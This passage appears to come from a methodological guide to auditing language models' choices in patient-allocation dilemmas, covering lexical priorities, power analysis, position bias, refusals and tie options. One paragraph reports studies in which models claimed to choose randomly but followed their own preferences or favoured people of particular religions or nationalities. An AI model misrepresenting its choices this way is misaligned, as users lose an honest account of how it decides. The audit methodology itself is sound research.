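Suppose a model picks the patient with the higher survival chance when the gap is at least 30 percentage points, and otherwise picks the younger patient. It would choose a 50-year-old with a 60% chance over a 70-year-old with an 80% chance, and a 30-year-old with a 40% chance over the 50-year-old. But it would choose the 70-year-old over the 30-year-old, because their survival gap is 40 points. No additive score can reproduce this cycle, because each patient would have to score higher than the next one in the cycle.

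With a strict lexical ordering, a regression can look fine and still mislead. Take the earlier model that uses the group label only to break ties in survival chance, and suppose that it now picks the opposite patient by mistake in 5% of cases. Because of the mistakes, the logit coefficients are finite. In the bed experiment they would be about 0.103 per survival point and 1.10 for group B, which makes the label worth about 11 survival points, although the true trade-off rate is zero. The predictions are wrong too:

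| Pair | Expected winner | Actual rate | Additive logit prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal survival, different groups | Group B patient | 95% | 75% |
| 20-point gap, better chance in group A, other patient in group B | Better chance | 95% | 72% |
| 20-point gap, same group | Better chance | 95% | 89% |
| 60-point gap, same group | Better chance | 95% | 99.8% |

The equation uses the same group coefficient whether or not survival is tied, so it understates the label's influence in ties and indicates an influence in other pairs, where there is none. An interaction between group and tied survival corrects this by allowing separate coefficients, which would be 2.94 for ties and zero for all other pairs.

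A researcher can test for a lexical ordering with pairs in which the leading attribute favours one patient and all the rest favour the other. Under a lexical rule, the model chooses the patient with the better leading attribute as often in these pairs as in any others, however small the lead. The researcher can then add dilemmas with smaller and smaller leads. If the model still chooses a patient with a 5-point survival advantage over one who is 40 years younger and has two children, the rule is close to lexical over the range that matters to a hospital. No experiment can rule out a trade-off at some still smaller lead.

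Asking a model for its priority order can't replace testing its choices, because the two can differ. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a Qwen model ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint but chose the patient with the ear complaint in 199 of 200 direct comparisons.

### Kidney allocation

The most detailed evidence of rigid priorities in medical allocation comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues. They gave nine models the same questions that people had answered in earlier studies. In an opening prompt, they told the models that the transplant almost always succeeds and that patients without one will probably die within a year, but not how long each patient would live with the new kidney.

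The first experiment had 14 scenarios. Patients were 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old, had up to two alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, and had up to two dependents. The patients differed in one attribute in nine scenarios and in two or three attributes in the other five. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When only the number of dependents differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer, whereas GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the one with more. But when the choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time, a difference that single-attribute comparisons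 would not have shown.

The second experiment used eight profiles, one for every combination of age (30 or 70), light or heavy drinking, and good health or skin cancer in remission. Each model chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs 30 times, and Dickerson and colleagues compared the results with the choices of 289 people. Many models put drinking first. People generally put age before drinking, but could still prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

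A strict priority order predicts exactly how many of its seven contests each profile will win. The table compares these predictions with two models' results.

| Profile | Strict order: age, drinking, health | DeepSeek-R1 | Strict order: drinking, age, health | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Young, light drinker, cancer | 86% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
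| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 71% | 72% | 43% | 43% |
| Young, heavy drinker, cancer | 57% | 53% | 29% | 34% |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 43% | 47% | 71% | 68% |
| Old, light drinker, cancer | 29% | 31% | 57% | 51% |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 14% | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Old, heavy drinker, cancer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Dickerson and colleagues say that both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes, and that Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash invariably chose the lighter drinker. The win rates show a few exceptions. They imply that DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient in about 96% of the 16 pairs, out of 28, that differed in age. Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker in about 96% of the 16 pairs that differed in drinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 93%.

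DeepSeek-R1's exceptions also don't look random. The old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer never won, while the old, healthy light drinker seems to have won about half of the exceptions. A model that gave age a very large but finite weight would produce this pattern.

An experiment with only two levels per attribute can't distinguish a lexical ordering from a large weight. If a model gave 4 points for being young, 2 for drinking little and 1 for being healthy, its choices would follow the strict age-first order exactly, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. The experiment therefore shows that an age difference of 40 years outweighed the other two differences combined in the DeepSeek models, but not that a difference of five years would.

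The order could also change with how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, but age before drinking when each pair appeared without them.

The models were similarly rigid in another set of scenarios, which had divided human respondents. In the models' choices, child dependents or drinking often did not make up for a difference in the number of serious crimes patients had committed, although people were willing to make that trade-off. Compared with people, the models also gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list.

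### Coin flips and fine-tuning

Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the 14 scenarios with the option to flip a coin. People used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar", made little difference overall.

Further training can change these priorities. The researchers collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people and fine-tuned four small open models on 30 of each person's decisions, 3,960 in all. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy in predicting the remaining decisions rose the most, from 58.0% to 76.7%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 77.6%. Fine-tuning also brought the models' choices closer to the human pattern on drinking and dependents.

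Before fine-tuning, none of the four models chose the coin flip. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Newer models have since replaced all nine that Dickerson and colleagues tested, so the drinking-first order may no longer hold. In a later study by Hosseini and colleagues, the 12 models tested mostly preferred a random draw, and letting them reason for longer tended, if anything, to strengthen that preference. But the questions in the two studies differed. The vignettes in the later study said that one patient had received the kidney because of the other's unhealthy behaviour, and this wording may itself have prompted the models to object. Repeating the original 28 pairs on current models, with and without a random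 draw, would show whether the priorities have changed.

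## How many dilemmas are needed

The 28 pairs in the kidney experiment were enough to show that some models almost always put age or drinking first. Measuring a small group effect takes far more dilemmas. The invented model in the bed experiment has a group effect of 4.8 percentage points. With 300 dilemmas, a model unaffected by the label would show an apparent effect at least that large about a quarter of the time.

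### The standard error of an AMCE

Suppose a researcher asks n independent dilemmas and draws each patient's group at random. About half the dilemmas then pair a group A patient with a group B patient. Only these help to estimate the group effect, because in the other half the winner and the loser come from the same group. If group B patients win a share q of the mixed pairs, the AMCE is q − ½. (In the earlier example, winning 60% of the mixed pairs gave an AMCE of 10 points.) A share close to one half has a standard error of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of observations, so:

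SE = 0.5 / √(n/2) ≈ 0.71 / √n

With 1,000 dilemmas, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% margin of error is ±4.4 points.

The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.80 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the other 0.84 ensures that four in five estimates pass that threshold. Solving for n gives:

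n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / effect² ≈ 3.92 / effect²

The first column of numbers below comes from this formula, and the others from the variations that follow.

| Effect to detect | Two levels, random pairs | Four levels, random pairs | Two levels, every pair mixed | Interaction of this size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 785 | 6,280 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 4,900 | 39,200 |
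| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,500 | 19,600 | 157,000 |

Detecting the invented model's group effect of 4.8 points takes about 1,700 dilemmas. The paired logit model would need about 1,100 if its equation is right, because it also uses the survival gap in each pair. Real effects can be much smaller. In Gillani and Baig's audit of doctor recommendations, names shifted the results by 1.3 to 2.9 points. In a choice between two patients, detecting a 1.3-point effect would take roughly 23,000 dilemmas, and detecting a 2.9-point effect would take roughly 4,700.

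### Levels, pairing and interactions

The number of dilemmas needed grows in proportion to the number of levels. If an attribute has four equally common levels instead of two, each level appears on half as many patients, so comparing any two levels takes twice as many dilemmas. Rare levels also require more dilemmas. If only 10% of patients belonged to group B, the researcher would need 2.8 times as many dilemmas as with an even split.

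Pairing a group A patient with a group B patient in every dilemma halves the number of dilemmas needed, since no dilemma is wasted on two patients from the same group. This pairing also doubles the AMCE, so the table gives the AMCE that the same model would have with random pairing.

Choosing one patient always means rejecting the other, so Ham and colleagues cluster the standard errors by dilemma to account for this dependence. With random pairing, ignoring the dependence barely changes the group effect's standard error, because the resulting mistakes in mixed and same-group pairs cancel out. When every pair is mixed, ignoring it makes the standard error about 30% too small.

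Interactions need the most data. To test whether the group effect differs between women and men, the researcher estimates it separately for each gender. Each estimate uses half the patients, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other adds the two variances, so the variance of the interaction is four times that of the AMCE. Detecting an interaction as large as the group effect therefore takes about four times as many dilemmas as detecting the group effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about 16 times as many.

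Asking all 4,560 pairs in the bed experiment would give 80% power to detect a group effect of 2.9 points, but an interaction would have to be at least 5.9 points. The earlier model that favours group B only among women is an easy case, because its interaction is twice its average group effect. About 1,700 dilemmas would be enough to detect either effect in that model.

In *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments*, Schuessler and Freitag (2020) derive power formulas for AMCEs and interactions that need only the expected effect sizes. They warn against small conjoint experiments, especially for detecting interactions or differences between subgroups.

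### Repeats and new dilemmas

Sending a language model the same prompts again soon stops making its average score more precise, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows. The variance of that score has one part that comes from differences between questions and another that comes from randomness in the answers to each question. Asking every question K times divides only the second part by K.

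In the invented model, a single choice has a variance of 0.25. About 0.09 comes from differences between dilemmas and 0.16 from randomness in the answers, so:

SE² = 2 × (0.09 + 0.16/K) / n

For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the whole 0.25 comes from differences between dilemmas. Here are the standard errors of the group effect for four ways of spending 4,000 queries:

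| Dilemmas × repeats | Invented model | Model that never varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 × 1 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 × 2 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 400 × 10 | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 × 100 | 6.8 points | 11.2 points |

New dilemmas are better in both cases, and for the model that never varies, repeats add nothing. GPT-5 hardly varied in Gandhi and Balas's repeat tests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for new questions and, once those ran out, new wordings.

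A few repeats are still useful for measuring how consistent a model is. If the answer is a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, the researcher can use those probabilities instead of repeats. One query then gives as much information as unlimited repeats, and the standard error for 4,000 dilemmas falls from 1.1 to 0.67 points in the invented model.

Lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent is a bad substitute for asking each question repeatedly. It changes the model's behaviour, and Miller shows that it can turn randomness within questions into variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions.

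Swapping one patient's label measures a single group effect efficiently when a model is very consistent. If a model always answers the same dilemma the same way, and the label changes 4.8% of its choices, always in favour of group B, about 160 swaps (320 queries) give 80% power. Random draws would need 1,700 queries, though they would also measure every other attribute. For the invented model, whose answers vary much more, swaps would take slightly more queries than random draws.

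Giving models the same dilemmas also reduces the number needed to compare them. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models' group effects takes about 3,140 dilemmas per model if each gets its own set. It takes half as many if both answer the same dilemmas and their choices have a correlation of 0.5.

### Vignettes as a sample

If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, asking all 4,560 pairs in both orders would give its exact AMCE for that vignette. But the result might not hold for a vignette about a ventilator or a transplant. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents.

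To make a claim about the wider range, the researcher has to treat the vignettes as a sample. Suppose the group effect varies between vignettes with a standard deviation of τ. With V vignettes and n dilemmas in total, the standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √(τ²/V + 0.5/n)

More dilemmas reduce only the second term. The table gives the 95% margin of error when τ is 3 points.

| Dilemmas in total | 7 vignettes | 70 vignettes |
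| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | ±3.9 points | ±2.3 points |
| 30,000 | ±2.9 points | ±1.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±2.8 points | ±0.7 points |

4,000 dilemmas spread over 70 vignettes are more informative about triage in general than a million spread over seven. The margins of error for seven vignettes are also wider, because the standard error is multiplied by 2.45 instead of 1.96. This multiplier depends on the number of vignettes, and is larger here because seven give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies.

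Gandhi and Balas's audit used seven vignettes. If these were a random sample of allocation decisions, a rough 95% interval for the average odds ratio of 8.07 for Black patients would run from about 6 to 11, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt for decisions like these. But the researchers chose the vignettes, and none involved an immediate threat to life, so no formula can extend the result to intensive care beds.

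There are two usual ways to include this uncertainty. *Clustered standard errors* allow the answers within each vignette to be related in any way. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this correction. The alternative is a regression with *random effects*, which estimates both the average group effect and how much it varies between vignettes. The group coefficient has to vary between vignettes, because letting only the constant vary would account for differences in the position effect but not in the group effect.

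Both methods are unreliable with only seven vignettes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* notes that bias-corrected standard errors or a special bootstrap are often preferable when there are few clusters. With clustered errors, the number of effects that can be tested jointly is also limited to one fewer than the number of clusters. Seven vignettes allow six, but Gandhi and Balas estimated 17 effects.

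Schuessler and Freitag show that surveys of people don't need standard errors clustered by respondent, though *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* clusters them that way throughout. Whether to cluster by vignette depends on the claim. Ordinary standard errors are adequate for the average effect over these vignettes, because each one contains the same random mix of patients. They are too small for a claim about other vignettes if the effect varies from one vignette to another.

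Different wordings of one dilemma raise the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it calculates uncertainty, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. The effect of wording varies by task. In Messing's data, wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score on a safety benchmark and 2.7% on the knowledge test. A group effect could be more sensitive to wording than these average scores. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which sources of variation matter before spending the rest of the budget.

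### Testing many effects at once

The bed experiment has eight effects to estimate. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 34%. Adding all 24 two-way interactions would raise that chance to 81%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the eight tests would need a p-value below 0.625%. Keeping 80% power then raises the number of dilemmas needed by 63%, to about 2,560 for a 5-point effect. If the researcher names group and gender as the main tests before collecting any data, only those two need the correction, and the increase falls to 21%.

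For a long list of exploratory tests, such as the interactions, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the effects a study reports, rather than the chance of any false positive. It can fail if the tests depend on each other in certain ways, so *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* also describes a version that works under any dependence.

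### When significant estimates mislead

A small experiment that detects a real effect can still overestimate its size. With 400 dilemmas, the standard error is 3.5 points, so only estimates more than 6.9 points from zero are significant. The invented model's true effect is 4.8 points. Its estimate would be significant 27% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 9 points, nearly double the true effect.

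If the true effect were 1 point, about 6% of experiments would find a significant effect. Those significant estimates would all overstate the effect's magnitude by at least 5.9 points, and about a fifth would have the wrong sign, suggesting that the model favours group A.

Statisticians call these mistakes Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. In *Subjects, Trials, and Levels*, Stefanelli and Lukac (2020) reviewed published conjoint experiments and simulated similar ones to see how common the errors were likely to be. The errors were especially pronounced for significant effects below 3 points in experiments with fewer than 3,000 choices or more than 15 levels.

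Stefanelli's course materials, *Intro to Conjoint Experiments*, simulate 600 people making five choices each. One level of a five-level attribute had a true effect of −3 points. Only 33% of the simulations detected it, and the significant estimates were 1.89 times too large on average. The standard error formula for five levels predicts almost the same power, 31%. In a second example, a subgroup of 200 people made four choices each, and the significant estimates of a 1-point effect were about ten times too large. That figure is imprecise because only about three of the 100 simulations gave a significant estimate.

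An audit that tests several models and highlights the one with the largest significant effect makes the exaggeration worse. Testing that model again on a fresh set of dilemmas gives an unbiased estimate.

### Stopping early

Researchers rarely know the size of an effect in advance, but if they use ordinary p-values and collect answers until the result is clear, they greatly increase the risk of a false positive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, published in October 2026, simulated an experiment in which no attribute had any effect. Checking the p-value after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced a significant result at some point in about 35% of runs. When the simulation continued to 100 million respondents, the figure passed 90%.

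The article's alternative is a measure of evidence called an *e-process*. For a single effect and a large sample, it is approximately:

E = √(λ / (λ + n)) × exp[ n × t² / (2 × (n + λ)) ]

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, n is the number of independent units collected so far, and λ is a constant that the researcher chooses before starting. If there is no effect, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most about 5%, however often the researcher checks. The researcher can therefore stop collecting data as soon as E reaches 20. In the same simulation, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

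Anytime-valid intervals have a stricter threshold than ordinary ones. With λ set for a planned sample of 2,500, the estimate at that sample size must be about 3.0 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test. In a reanalysis of a survey of 18,021 respondents about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and anytime-valid intervals for 20.

The method saves the most dilemmas when the effect is larger than expected. If a researcher planned 9,800 dilemmas to detect a 2-point effect, but the model had the invented model's effect of 4.8 points, E would typically reach 20 after about 2,300 dilemmas. In the article's simulations, when the effect was two to three times larger than planned for, the method saved about 65% to 80% of the sample on average.

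The researcher has to send the dilemmas in random order. If all the ventilator vignettes came first, stopping early could leave out the other vignettes entirely. For claims about vignettes in general, the researcher has to count vignettes instead of dilemmas, because the vignettes are the independent units. Lindon's *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) provides the underlying theory, which allows for clusters, but the large-sample approximation then needs many vignettes.

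Stopping at the first significant result also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a chance run of answers can trigger the stop. The researcher can instead continue until the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero. This rule is more useful for an audit that may find a group effect close to zero.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model ignores the group label. After 1,000 dilemmas, even an estimate of zero is still compatible with an effect of 4 points in either direction.

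To call an effect negligible, the researcher first has to decide how large an effect would matter. The hospital in the earlier example tolerated a group effect of up to 1 point either way. Reducing the 95% margin of error to ±1 point takes:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 19,200 dilemmas

But this is only enough to report the effect with that precision. With a margin of ±1 point, the whole interval would fit inside the hospital's limits only if the estimate were exactly zero.

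An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the effect is at least 1 point in one direction or the other and looks for evidence against both possibilities. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. If the true effect is zero, 19,200 dilemmas give only about a 25% chance of passing. An 80% chance takes:

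n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 42,800 dilemmas

Pairing patients from different groups in every dilemma would halve the number of dilemmas needed, from 42,800 to 21,400. A tolerance of 2 points would instead cut the 42,800 to 10,700. Researchers need to set the tolerance before seeing the results, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, because otherwise they could always choose one wide enough for the model to pass.

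The bed experiment has only 9,120 different prompts, counting both orders, so reaching 42,800 dilemmas would require about five wordings or vignettes. Five would be far too few to support a claim about triage in general if the group effect varied much between them. If the effect had a standard deviation of 3 points between vignettes, the experiment would need nearly 80 vignettes for an 80% chance of showing that the average effect is within 1 point of zero, even with unlimited dilemmas in each.

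## Position, forced choice, refusal and conversation history

Using more dilemmas reduces random error, but it doesn't remove errors that come from how the researcher asks the question. If a model tends to choose whichever patient is listed first, a larger sample won't correct that bias. Forced choices, refusals and earlier answers in the same conversation can also distort the results, however large the sample.

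### The order of the patients

Listing order matters most when neither patient has a clear advantage. In the invented model, a patient's chance of being chosen over an identical patient rises from 38% when listed second to 62% when listed first. If the patient's survival chance is 60 percentage points higher than the competitor's, the rise is only from 92% to 97%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models, where position bias was concentrated in choices between options of nearly equal value to the model.

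The effect of option order varies in size and direction. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model gave the same answer to 98.6% of repeated identical prompts, but reversing the order of the two options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model chose the second option more often in the first study, but chose the two positions almost equally often in the other. Across 27 runs in which models chose between texts, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

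*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models are less affected by the position of the options in multiple-choice tests. But those questions have a correct answer, and a choice between two similar patients may not. The GPT-5 model that Gandhi and Balas tested chose the first patient in 76.6% of dilemmas.

The most thorough remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders. If a patient wins with probability p₁ when listed first and p₂ when listed second, the paired logit model separates the two influences:

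effect of the attributes = ½ × [log odds of p₁ + log odds of p₂]

effect of position = ½ × [log odds of p₁ − log odds of p₂]

In the earlier worked example, the 50-year-old man won 45% of the time when listed first and 23% when listed second. The log odds are −0.20 and −1.20, so the attributes contribute −0.70, and position adds 0.50 when he is listed first and subtracts 0.50 when he is listed second. Without a position effect, he would win 33% of the time.

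It is cheaper to randomise the order and estimate the position effect in the regression, as Gandhi and Balas did. When order has a strong influence, win rates alone understate the effect of the group label. With a group coefficient of 0.30, the group B label would raise a patient's chance against an otherwise identical group A patient by 7.4 percentage points if order had no influence, but by only 2.5 if the first of two identical patients won 91% of the time.

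Some researchers drop the pairs in which the winner changes with the order. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, this changed the win rate in each comparison by 14.5 percentage points on average and by up to 42.4. Suppose that a model chooses the group B patient in both orders in 30% of mixed pairs, chooses the group A patient in both orders in 20%, and changes its choice with the order in the remaining 50%. Group B patients win 55% of all the answers, but 60% once the researcher drops the inconsistent pairs. If a hospital listed patients in random order, the model would choose the group B patient 55% of the time. The 60% describes only the pairs in which order made no difference, and the patients in those pairs tend to be less alike.

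### Inconsistency as measurement error

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, keep the inconsistent answers and correct for them. They assume that a person has a fixed preference in every pair but reports the opposite by mistake with probability τ. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong:

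agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Solving for τ gives the correction:

τ = ½ × [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)]

corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

Researchers reran eight published conjoint studies with new respondents and repeated the first question at the end with the two profiles in the opposite order. People chose the same profile between 73.0% and 80.7% of the time. Across all the researchers' surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question. With 75% agreement, the probability of a mistaken choice (τ) is about 15%, and correcting for these mistakes multiplies every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by 1.41. The correction can also reverse a difference between two subgroups of respondents if one makes more mistakes than the other.

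The correction assumes that mistakes are unrelated to preferences, and Clayton and colleagues found little sign that reliability depended on which profiles people saw. They tested 48 pairs of news articles in two samples, and how consistently people answered a pair in one sample was not significantly correlated with how consistently they answered it in the other (correlation 0.23).

The correction suits language models less well. In the paired logit model, randomness is part of the choice itself, and there is no hidden correct answer to misreport. Clayton and colleagues say in their supplement that researchers should not use the correction if choices work this way and contain no additional mistakes, though they think this is rarely true of people. The invented model would repeat its answer to an identical prompt about 68% of the time, so the correction would raise its group AMCE from 4.8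 to about 8 points. A hospital that used the model would still see an effect of 4.8 points. Even a version of the model that ignored order and always chose the patient with the higher score would have an AMCE of only 7.1.

The formula also assumes that the mistakes in the two answers are independent. A position effect violates this assumption, because reversing the order pushes the second answer toward the other patient. Suppose a model follows the order in 40% of pairs, regardless of the patients' attributes, and answers consistently in the rest. The observed AMCE is then 60% of the AMCE among the consistent pairs, so the right multiplier is 1.67, but the formula gives 2.24. If the model follows the order in half the pairs or more, the formula has no usable solution. R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* describes software that applies the correction using one repeated question,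 so a researcher could easily use the software on a language model without checking these assumptions.

The correction is more useful when an audit compares a model with people. The invented panel's AMCE for 80% survival instead of 20% was 40 points, compared with 50.6 for Model M, so the model appears to give survival more weight than the panel does. But if the panel's answers agreed only 75% of the time because of mistakes, its corrected AMCE would be about 57 points, and Model M would give survival less weight than the panel.

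### When a label only breaks ties

When a model must choose between otherwise equal patients, even a very weak preference can decide the choice. Suppose a model always picks the patient with the higher score, and being in group B adds as much to the score as a tenth of a percentage point of survival chance. Group B patients would win every dilemma against otherwise identical group A patients, but lose whenever the group A patient's chance of survival was one percentage point higher. The 100% win rate shows that the group label can break a tie, but gives almost no information about how much weight the model puts on it.

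In a study published in August 2026, Hosseini and colleagues asked models to give a kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide randomly. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. The patients differed only in that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before stopping. A doctor expected both patients to do equally well.

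The models rated Patient B's responsibility for the habit almost the same as people did in an earlier study (an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, against 4.42 for people). But the models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. The models also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people).

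Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose Patient A and never used the random option, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose Patient B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people. The habit still had some influence. The models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when both patients had known about the health risk, but in only 7.5% when neither had known or had easy access to the information.

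The wording of the third option mattered somewhat. Five models chose it 79.3% of the time when it was worded "decide randomly", 73.5% when it was "flip a coin" and 59.1% when it was "decline to choose". Wording is unlikely to explain why models in the earlier kidney experiment rarely flipped a coin. The patients in that experiment differed in age, dependents or health, which the models evidently treated as reasons to choose between them.

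When a model opts for a random draw, something other than the model should carry it out. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to pick randomly between two leisure activities to break a tie for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher in a separate conversation, and mostly presented their picks as random. White Circle reports the same problem in *KillBench*, where models that claimed to choose randomly among four people sometimes picked the person of a particular religion or nationality more than 40% of the time.

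A tie option doesn't prevent the researcher from estimating a group effect. An ordered logit model treats a tie as a middle answer, which the model gives when the two scores are close. If d is the score difference in favour of the group B patient, and c is a threshold estimated from the data, then:

log odds of choosing B = d − c

log odds of choosing A = −d − c

With a d of 0.30 and a c of 2, the model chooses the group B patient 15% of the time, chooses the group A patient 9% of the time and calls a tie about 75% of the time. Group B patients win 63% of the definite choices. If a lottery settles the ties, group B patients get the bed 53% of the time, compared with 57% under a forced choice without a position effect. Auditors should state which of these figures they are reporting.

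The test proposed earlier for GPT-5, which varies both the tie option and the prognoses, should therefore include small survival gaps. If the group effect disappears once one patient's chance of survival is 5 points higher, the label was little more than a tiebreaker. If the effect persists when the gap is 20 points, it could lead to avoidable deaths.

### When the model refuses to answer

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable across all the dilemmas the researcher asks. It doesn't make them comparable across the ones the model answers. Suppose that 1,000 dilemmas each pair a group A patient with a group B patient, and that the model would choose each group equally often if it always answered. But it refuses more often when it would have chosen the group A patient:

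| Choice if the model always answered | Dilemmas | Refused | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A patient | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Group B patient | 500 | 50 | 450 |

Group B patients win 60% of the answered dilemmas, although the underlying choices are even. More dilemmas would only make the 60% more precise.

Refusals depend on the people a prompt mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model it tested refused most often when the prompt named Jews or Muslims, and least often when it named Taoists. The effect of leaving out unanswered cases varies by model. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), models used voters' names to classify them demographically. Dropping the voters whom Claude Haiku 4.5 left unclassified shifted an estimate of age by 4.4 years. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shift was only about 0.3 years and not clearly different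 from zero. Claude's explicit refusals and its answers of "unknown" shifted the estimate in opposite directions, so researchers should count them separately.

The format of the answer can change the refusal rate as well. White Circle, which sells AI safety products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe, published *KillBench*'s refusal rates for two answer formats in April 2026. These are some of the rates for its scenarios about whom to save:

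| Model | Free text | Fixed data format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 33% |

White Circle emphasises that refusals fell sharply in the fixed format, but they rose for Mistral Large and Kimi K2.5. It also reports that the models' choices were more biased in that format. However, Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered only 1% of the free-text prompts but nearly all of the fixed-format ones. Some of the apparent increase in bias could therefore come from differences in which scenarios the model answered.

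Counting refusals as unbiased answers can hide bias. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif and Sadek, 2026) ran seven automated bias tests on the refusals that audits usually discard. One test, based on a word list, scored the refusals as free of bias, which reduced the measured gap between nationalities. None of the seven detected that the refusals were unevenly distributed.

It is better to treat refusal as a separate outcome. Because the model refuses a whole dilemma and not one patient, the researcher should compare refusal rates between dilemmas with two group A patients, those with two group B patients and those with one of each. Large differences are a warning sign, but similar rates don't rule out the problem. In the example, the model refuses 25% of mixed pairs and might refuse 25% of the others too.

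The researcher can also calculate the range of results that the refusals could hide. If the model would have chosen the group A patient in all 250 refused dilemmas, group B patients would be chosen in 45% of all dilemmas. If it would have chosen the group B patient in all 250, the figure would be 70%. This range includes 50%, so the answers alone can't show that the model favours group B. For a hospital, the outcome also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the hospital held a lottery after each refusal, group B patients would get the bed 57.5% of the time.

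### Earlier answers in the conversation

After giving a bed to a group B patient, a model might choose a group A patient next to make its choices look balanced, or it might choose group B again. Either would violate the assumption of no carryover, and an AMCE averaged over a long conversation could differ from one estimated in fresh conversations.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* measured how a single earlier answer influenced the next one. Each of the four models first divided its recommendation between Person A and Person B, who had a slightly lower chance of successful treatment. The researchers then asked again with one added sentence, for example that Person A had no dependents and Person B was a primary caregiver. They asked this second question both with the model's first answer visible and in a new conversation.

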